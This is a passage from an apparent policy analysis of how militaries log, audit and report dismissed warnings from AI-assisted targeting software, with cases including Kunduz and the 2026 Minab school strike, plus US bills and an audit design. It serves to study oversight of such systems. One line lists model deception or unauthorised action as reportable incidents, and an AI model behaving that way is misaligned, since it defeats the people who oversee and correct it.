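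A program that compared each target with the list could have found the match in well under a second. Of the four cases, this is the best one for advisory software because the information was certain, the building did not move, and the comparison needed no image recognition. A person at Bagram would still have had to pass the warning to the crew by voice within the minute. Loading the list on the aircraft would have been safer because the check would have worked even after the data link failed. This strike is also a good case for the map-based veto described earlier, which could have held fire even if no one noticed a warning.

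Investigators had witnesses and recordings of the crew's conversation. In April 2016 US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, released a report of about 3,000 pages with many passages blacked out. It did not include the gunship's video. The military said the attack lasted about half an hour, while MSF said it lasted around an hour. Time-stamped video could help resolve the difference.

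MSF objected mainly to the American military investigating itself. It asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body established under Additional Protocol I. The commission offered its services but did not get the consent it needed from the United States and Afghanistan. The United States relied on its own investigation, along with NATO and Afghan ones. CENTCOM concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they had not known that the building was a hospital. MSF could not test that conclusion because it did not have access to all the evidence.

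Sixteen people received administrative penalties and none faced criminal charges. The military said it would load important information, including protected sites, onto aircraft before take-off. This was a direct response to one of the failures. A log of the aircraft's data could have revealed that failure before the attack if anybody had been checking whether crews loaded the list of protected sites.

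### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and cites Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians. Airwars identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Some Iranian state media reports put it at 168 children and 14 adults.

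The school had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images indicate that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The table shows how well public evidence supports the main claims about the strike.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
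| An American missile hit the school | Preliminary finding of the US military, according to officials; President Trump has disputed it |
| The target information was out of date | Also a preliminary finding, according to officials |
| Commanders bypassed software warnings | Alleged by anonymous sources |
| AI software selected the school as a target | Not established; officials called new technology an unlikely cause |
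| The attack was a war crime | A UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe so; no court has ruled |
| Who approved the target, and what that person saw | Not public |

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the adjacent base, and fragments consistent with Tomahawk parts. It adds that only the United States is known to use Tomahawks in this war. AP could not verify how many munitions struck the school itself. Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

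CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, reports that, according to investigators' early findings, CENTCOM had created the target coordinates from outdated information. An American official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that this information had not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs. The people who prepared the target did not know that it was a school.

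### Warnings about old information

In July CNN reported a more serious allegation, which makes Minab the closest of the four cases to a dismissed warning. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, that commanders ignored them for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

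Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarized CNN's report in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). Yuan Yuan writes that both of the military's target databases, the older Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the newer Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), indicated that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior Pentagon officials were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, some with information ten years old.

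The alerts reportedly flagged old information but did not identify the building as a school. If most entries on the list carried the same alert, commanders could not have used it to tell the school from a storage shed with an equally old entry. The alerts were still a reason to check newer images. One from December 2025 apparently shows people playing in the school yard, and an analyst who looked at it might have questioned the target.

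Lack of time is also a weaker excuse here than in the convoy example. The building was not moving, and commanders chose when to start the war. They could have left an unverified target until the second week. They were short of time largely because of the schedule their superiors had set.

Nobody outside the military knows whether an alert for this building appeared on the approving commander's screen, whether the commander had to close it, or whether the platform recorded anyone doing so. The answers would show whether the commander accepted a known risk or received a list from which someone else had already removed the alerts.

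### Whether AI chose the target

American forces used AI in this campaign. The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, lets staff plan strikes in a single program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause of the school strike than new technology.

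These were early statements by unnamed officials whose own organisation was under investigation, so they don't settle the question. But the main alternative explanation, an old database entry that nobody corrected, accounts for the strike without any AI. AI could still have contributed indirectly. Software that helps a staff assemble targets in minutes will pass on an outdated entry as quickly as a correct one, and may leave people less time to question it. To find out, investigators would need to know which program first put the building on a strike list and whether a person or a model carried the old entry forward.

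Crootof, a law professor, blames the Pentagon and groups Minab with Kunduz and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The comparison helps correct accounts that start with the algorithm, because the Kunduz hospital was on a list that staff could access more than ten years before Maven was used to plan strikes on Iran.

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If CNN's sources are right, the Minab strike supports the witnesses' concern, whether or not AI chose the target, because people approved the strike without a check that the software had flagged as needed.

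Some targeting experts want more automation in response. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a human reviewer. This would probably have produced a better warning than the reported alerts, because a school listed on a map gives commanders a reason to stop that the age of an entry does not. The warning would still be only advisory, so commanders who bypassed the earlier alerts might bypass it too.

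### An investigation that stayed inside the command

The military usually assesses a strike in three stages. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military completed the first two within a week of the Minab attack, and that they indicated the US was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, normally from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that review.

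Cohen's sources and a US official disagree about why the third stage was dropped. The official said that an independent investigation, announced in March, replaced it and that the two could not run together. One of the sources said they could have, and that the Pentagon was in "damage control". That source linked the decision to a third-stage DIA assessment in 2025 that contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director later lost his job. The motive is one source's account, but the 2025 dispute is public.

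A general from outside CENTCOM led the independent investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to lawmakers. CENTCOM then held it back, a delay the official attributed to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's sources said that the command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read it while American forces were still striking Iran. If that is true, the secrecy hindered accountability and also kept other commanders from using the findings to check their own targets.

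In June senators sought to withhold Secretary Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). About two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account, which would not have required the Pentagon to reveal its intelligence sources. In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to an article in Crust News with an openly critical headline, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

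A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and rejected the explanation that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

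The mission's finding and the American one could both be true if the missile hit the building American forces had aimed at, and they believed it belonged to the base. The legal dispute would then be about whether they had done enough to check. The most important evidence would be records of the alerts and of what commanders did about them.

Little is public about what the Pentagon has changed, though The Decoder reports that the Pentagon announced a new initiative on AI agents. Before the war, Hegseth cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at Congress's direction. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, says this stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists. One former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing was a natural result of such cuts, but the public evidence does not show that a fully staffed office would have caught this entry.

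### When the right information existed

In every case in the table below, somebody or something on the attacking side already had information that could have prevented the attack.

| Case | Where the correct information was | What a veto would have needed | First detailed official findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | In Aegis, on small readouts | A rule against firing on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code | About 7 weeks later |
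| Tornado | Outside the battery, in the wider air picture | A working link to that picture | About 14 months later |
| Kunduz | On a no-strike list at headquarters | The list on board the gunship | Nearly 7 months later |
| Minab | In an analyst's earlier finding and recent images | A rule against striking targets with old information | Unpublished after 7 months |

The same veto would not have worked in every case. On the Vincennes, a machine that could overrule the crew might have saved 290 people, but Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile and so would not have stopped the crew from firing. At Minab, a rule that blocked every target with old information would have stopped the strike on the school, but also many attacks on real military sites. Commanders in a hurry would have wanted that rule switched off, and a log of who switched it off might then have been more useful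 to investigators than the alerts.

The delays in the last column depend little on the quality of the records. The Navy published its findings on the Vincennes quickly even though the tapes had embarrassed its senior officer, and in 2021 the Pentagon took responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month. According to the sources, the military knew within a week that it had probably hit the school in Minab, so a better recorder would not have shortened the wait.

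Better records could, however, help show that evidence is authentic. In July Trump suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the school might be "AI generated". A log would be much harder to dismiss as fake if an outside body had held its latest hash since the day of the strike, but the Pentagon would still have to release the log.

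## Who must keep, read and report the records

An army could build every safeguard described so far, from hash chains to a spare copy in a second vehicle, without requiring anyone to read the log. In the United States, binding rules cover auditing weapons and reporting suspected violations of the law of war. Rules for logging targeting software's advice are only proposals, and most of their reporting clauses concern machine faults. A commander who dismissed a correct warning might therefore never appear in an incident report.

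### What binds American forces now

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last reissued in January 2023, requires weapon systems to be auditable but does not cover software that only advises. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and, as CSIS points out, ordered annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated version.

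Directive 2311.01, which governs the Pentagon's law-of-war programme, applies regardless of the equipment a unit uses. A commander or other responsible official must report an incident when credible information points to a possible violation of the law of war. The official need only judge that the information merits further review, not that a violation took place. People normally report through the chain of command, but they may also go to the military police, a military lawyer or an inspector general.

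This duty depends on someone finding the information. In the convoy example, the log contains a warning about an ambulance and, 27 seconds later, an order with no reason attached. An outsider who read that might consider it credible information, especially if a hospital had reported a missing ambulance. But no outsider is required to read the log, and the official who decides whether to report may be the commander who gave the order. The weapon operator never saw the warning, so has nothing to report.

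### Four Senate bills

Between 2 and 8 June 2026, senators introduced four bills that would require record-keeping, incident reporting or testing. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require AI systems to keep "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for a later review. The convoy log would meet much of this requirement. However, the bill sets no minimum period for keeping records, does not mention what the screen displayed, and applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

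Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO) has similar wording without that qualification. It also requires the record to name an accountable "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. For the convoy, that could be a general who never saw the road, so an investigator would also need the name of the battalion commander, whose actions the record should include.

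HALO applies to weapon systems that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action, so it might not cover software with no link to a weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* covers such software more clearly, because it classes target recommendation for lethal operations as a "high-consequence" use. Before deployment, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the system met the bill's requirements, which include logs and record retention good enough to support an investigation.

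The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, focuses on testing and review. It exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which a supplier could cite to keep advisory software out. The bill also classifies weapons by the danger to life if they fail, but classifies other AI by whether it uses protected personal data or could severely disrupt a mission, and a program that overlooked ambulances might do neither.

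| Bill | Covers advisory targeting software? | Records | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, S. 4682 | Yes | Target data, decision logic, operator actions | Central repository, including near misses |
| Schiff, S. 4697 | If it is part of a weapon system | The same, plus the accountable commander | Central repository run by the Pentagon's test office |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | Yes | Logs and retention sufficient for an investigation | Suppliers of the most capable models report within 72 hours or 7 days |
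| Coons and Reed, S. 4707 | Doubtful | Test and monitoring data | Annual report to Congress on how the law is working |

### Whether a dismissed warning is an incident

Kelly's bill would require people to report incidents to its repository, including malfunctions, unexpected behaviour, and failures between people and machines that affect a commander's control. They would also have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target.

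If the third vehicle in the convoy was an ambulance, the software's recommendation to strike it would probably belong in the repository, whether or not the commander followed it. The warning 31 seconds later might not, because it was correct, it appeared on the screen, and the commander kept full control throughout. The defence secretary could add dismissed warnings under a general category for other safety-related events, but the bill does not require this.

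Gillibrand's incident notices have the same gap. They cover stolen or tampered models, serious vulnerabilities, and worrying behaviour such as deception or unauthorised action. A supplier would have 72 hours to report theft or tampering and seven days to report the rest, and the secretary would then have seven days to tell Congress. The two armed services committees could learn of a tampered model within ten days of its discovery. But they would have no right under this clause to learn that a commander had fired despite a sound model's warning of an ambulance, unless the secretary decided that such cases needed prompt notice.

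Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that few of the Senate proposals specifically require monitoring or reporting of civilian harm, or of people relying too heavily on a machine. A drafter could close much of the gap by adding a category for any strike that a commander ordered while a warning about a protected person or object was open. Most such warnings are false, so the category would include many harmless cases, and whoever ran the repository would need a quick way to sort them.

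### Clauses that make a system stop

The Coons–Reed bill would write into law Directive 3000.09's rule that a system must end an engagement, or get further input from its operator, when it cannot stay within the intended limits. An advisory system does not carry out engagements itself, so at most it could prompt the commander to check whether a recommendation still fits the mission, which is a kind of warning.

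HALO goes further and would make its systems require a review by the designated commander before any action likely to hit people or objects the operators did not mean to target. If the convoy software came under this clause, a strong enough warning would hold the battalion commander's order until a more senior officer had reviewed the case, which would make the system a veto design. A 35 per cent chance of an ambulance is arguably too low to count as "likely", but a 60 per cent chance would be hard to dismiss that way.

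Another HALO clause forbids unmanned weapons from picking new targets when communications fail. It would not affect the convoy software, because a person chooses the target whether or not the link to headquarters works.

### The defence bill of December 2026

These ideas had the best chance of becoming law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee largely followed Coons and Reed but took substantial parts from Kelly's bill. The committee's version would require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to Just Security, it would also have the Pentagon train people to question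 and override an AI system's output.

The House would instead order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calling this a "big change". The updated policy would have to address auditability, traceability and accountability. A separate section would create a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

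The House wording therefore more clearly covers advisory software, while the Senate wording is more definite about what a system must record. The House would also leave the details to the Pentagon, and a later secretary could loosen a directive without Congress changing the law.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated from both versions. The committee did not say in its announcement what became of the clauses on records, repositories or stopping outside set limits, so their survival is unconfirmed. The negotiated *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a section on the deputy directors of the Pentagon's test office and the availability of its annual reports. The bill will not bind anyone until Congress passes it and it becomes law.

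A separate House bill would give auditors a simple requirement to check. For the first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In the convoy example, the commander tried to make such a check by questioning the intelligence officer, but the question was missing from the log.

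### Allies and treaties

Britain and Australia have a treaty duty that the United States lacks. Both belong to Additional Protocol I, which requires states to make their commanders report breaches of the Geneva Conventions and the protocol to the competent authorities. Like the American directive, this duty covers breaches by people and does not require machines to keep logs.

Their rules on AI itself are mostly policy. JSP 936, which the British defence ministry published in 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including software unconnected to weapons, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI. At UN weapons talks in 2019, Australia described a series of controls, from design and legal review to evaluation after a mission. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI include accountability and traceability, but let each member decide what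 to record and who may read it.

The European Union has much more specific rules for civilian AI. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients, to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and suppliers must report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as software that ranks vehicles to bomb.

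No treaty is about to fill the gap. In November 2026, states reviewed the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, they failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate. A treaty might not have covered advisory software anyway, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention.

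### Three routes for a dismissed warning

A designer or legislator who wants someone to read dismissed warnings has to decide where the records go. They can stay in the unit, go automatically to higher command, or go to an inspector or lawyer outside the chain of command.

| | Kept in the unit | Copied to higher command | Copied to an independent inspector or lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | None for the unit; outsiders wait until they ask | Seconds, if the link works | Seconds to send, but days or weeks to obtain the related intelligence |
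| Secrecy | Few people see the record | Existing military networks can carry it | More people need clearance and access to sources |
| Commander's incentive | Little reason to fear the record | Obey the machine to protect a career | Document a reason, or obey to avoid prosecution |
| Flooding | A few warnings for each unit | Staff must read them while directing a battle | Every unit's warnings reach one office |

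Keeping the record in the unit is the best way to learn quickly. The commander and the intelligence officer could look at the image of the muddy roof that evening and agree to request a second camera pass earlier next time. The number of cases would also be manageable. In the 1,000-strike example, commanders who heeded half the warnings dismissed 58, or about three per unit across 20 units. But three cases are too few to reveal a pattern, and the officers best placed to raise a concern depend on the commander for their next promotion.

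Higher command can compare units, and may notice that one battalion dismisses warnings about ambulances far more often than its neighbours. But it is also likely to be busy. Just Security cites reports that the American military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. At the rate in the example, that would mean a dismissed warning every 25 minutes. A headquarters that had demanded this pace would also have little desire to learn that it caused mistakes.

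Automatic copies could also make the senior officers who receive them answerable under command responsibility. One dismissed warning would rarely be enough for that, because most warnings are false, but thirty from the same battalion might be. Superiors would therefore have a reason to read the copies, but also to prefer not to receive them. The Minab case suggests a further weakness, since CENTCOM reportedly let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned.

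An inspector outside the chain of command has less to lose from a bad finding, but an independent inquiry can still be slow. Australia's Inspector-General of the Defence Force began an inquiry into special forces in Afghanistan in 2016 and reported in 2020 that there was credible information that they had unlawfully killed 39 people. The inquiry had to reconstruct events from witnesses years later, and an automatic copy of the records would have given it better evidence to start with. A lawyer who advised the commander on a strike is not independent and should not audit it.

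Secrecy is the strongest objection to this route, but the inspector does not need access to everything at once. The terminal could send the encrypted record immediately, along with a short notice that a commander had ordered a strike while a warning was open. The inspector would get the keys to the video and intelligence only for cases that needed a closer look. The command being audited should not have sole control of the keys, because it could then refuse to hand them over.

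The best arrangement probably combines the routes. The record would go at once to an archive that neither the unit nor its headquarters could alter, and reviewers outside the chain of command would read it first. The unit would keep a copy to learn from. Higher command would receive the cases reviewers considered serious, along with regular figures on how often each unit heeded correct and incorrect warnings. This should weaken commanders' incentive to obey the machine, because their superiors would seldom see a dismissed warning before reviewers had judged whether dismissing it was reasonable.

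People also need a way to report what no system records. Kelly's bill would let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal, but only about a system's reliability or interface. An officer who thought the commander was ignoring good warnings would need other protection. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* reports that HALO would protect whistleblowers, and that protection might cover such an officer.

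Kelly would also model the repository on aviation safety reporting. In the United States, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before passing the lessons to the regulator. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An army could offer similar protection to a commander who explained a dismissed warning within a few days, but not for a suspected war crime, so reviewers would have to identify such cases early.

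### A staged audit

No office could fully investigate every dismissed warning in a large campaign. A workable audit would save evidence from every strike, briefly review every dismissed warning, and investigate a small share of those warnings in depth.

**Preservation** should start automatically when the order goes out. The terminal sends the warnings, the responses, the order and the latest hash to the outside archive. If a warning was open, the system also blocks deletion of the video, the exact version of the model and any radio recordings. None of this delays the order, so the system remains advisory-only.

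The archive should also keep the basic record of unflagged strikes, because survivors may report harm weeks later. The six-month minimum in the EU's civilian rules would be too short, because the Pentagon had still not published its report on Minab more than seven months after the strike.

**Triage** could take about 20 minutes per case and be done within three days of the strike. A reviewer from outside the unit would ask whether the warning was visible before the order, whether the commander had time to check it, what else the commander knew, and whether anyone had reported civilian harm. The reviewer should get the commander's account before showing them the log, so that the log does not shape their memory.

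The convoy case would go to full review, because the commander seems to have had time for a second camera pass and gave no reason for skipping it. The commander might explain this, for example by saying that they had asked the intelligence officer, but someone should check that account with the officer.

A **full review** would take weeks. Investigators would use later images, hospital records and witnesses to try to identify the third vehicle. They would also rerun the model on the saved video. They should ask who set the countdown and why the weapon operator did not receive the warning. Otherwise, the review will examine only the officer named in the log. If credible information of a violation emerges at any stage, reviewers should report it immediately under Directive 2311.01.

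**Random sampling** lets auditors examine strikes that the system did not flag. If commanders know that auditors examine only flagged strikes, they have less reason to take care over the others, and a supplier could reduce scrutiny of its product by making it warn less often. The sample should also include some strikes that commanders called off, so that auditors can estimate how many sound strikes the warnings prevented.

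The table estimates the work for 1,000 proposed strikes, using the example in which commanders heeded half the warnings. The times and the number of full reviews are assumptions.

| Task | Cases | Hours per case | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of dismissed warnings | 58 | 0.33 | 19 |
| Full review | 12 | 40 | 480 |
| Random sample of unflagged strikes | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Random sample of strikes called off after a warning | 20 | 2 | 40 |
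| **Total** | | | **659** |

American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran over 40 days, according to an Airwars count cited by Just Security. For a campaign with that many proposed strikes, the audit would take about 11,200 hours, or 11 full-time reviewers for six months. This assumes that each full review takes 40 hours. If each took 400, the audit would need about 81 reviewers. An investigation as large as the one into the Kunduz hospital strike could take far longer than 400 hours.

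Sampling works much better across a whole campaign than within one unit. In the 1,000-strike example, 2 of the 884 unflagged strikes were mistaken, and an auditor would have to examine about 600 unflagged strikes for a 90 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. At the same rates, a campaign of 17,000 strikes would have 34 mistakes among 15,028 unflagged strikes. The table's 60 cases per thousand would give a sample of 1,020, which would have about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one mistake. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, and two hours with old images may not be enough.

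If auditors thoroughly examined 300 randomly chosen strikes and found no mistakes, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of unflagged strikes were mistaken. In a campaign of 17,000 strikes, even a rate just below 1 per cent could mean about 150 mistaken strikes, so a clean sample of that size would be only limited reassurance.

### Reviewers and their budgets

The Senate committee's framework would add to the work of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, by requiring it to ensure that AI systems perform as expected against enemies who adapt. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. HALO would have the office run the incident repository. Kelly would have it certify certain autonomous weapons and publish testing standards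 within 18 months.

Cuts to testing would weaken later audits. If nobody checks before deployment that the software records its warnings, an auditor who finds an empty log cannot tell whether the software detected nothing or failed to record a warning.

The test office is also the wrong body to judge commanders, because its expertise is in equipment. Strike reviews need lawyers, image analysts and people who know how units plan attacks. Kelly's bill would create a civilian-harm office to coordinate such investigations across the department. Just Security says resources for this work have shrunk drastically since early 2025, though the policies formally remain. It also finds that the Senate bills do not cover reviews of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm.

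### Suppliers who hold the data

Part of the record may belong to a company. In a sworn declaration quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok contributed to work in Palantir's Maven system. American forces used this work to strike 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. An auditor of one of those strikes might need Palantir's record of what appeared on the screen and xAI's record of which model version produced it.

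Gillibrand's bill would require incident reports only from suppliers of "frontier" models, the large general-purpose systems that the secretary designates as important to national security. A company that sold a small program for recognising ambulances might not have to report, even if that program had produced the decisive warning. The time limit for reporting also starts when the supplier discovers the problem, so a supplier that monitors its product less closely may have less to report.

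Contracts could deal with much of this before the first strike. The government should receive its own copy of every log entry as the system writes it, in a format it can read without the supplier's software. The supplier should have to preserve data within hours of a notice and give investigators access to the model version a unit used. These duties need to outlast the contract. Otherwise, when the Pentagon replaces a supplier, as it set out to do with Anthropic, it may lose the ability to rerun the model behind a disputed strike.
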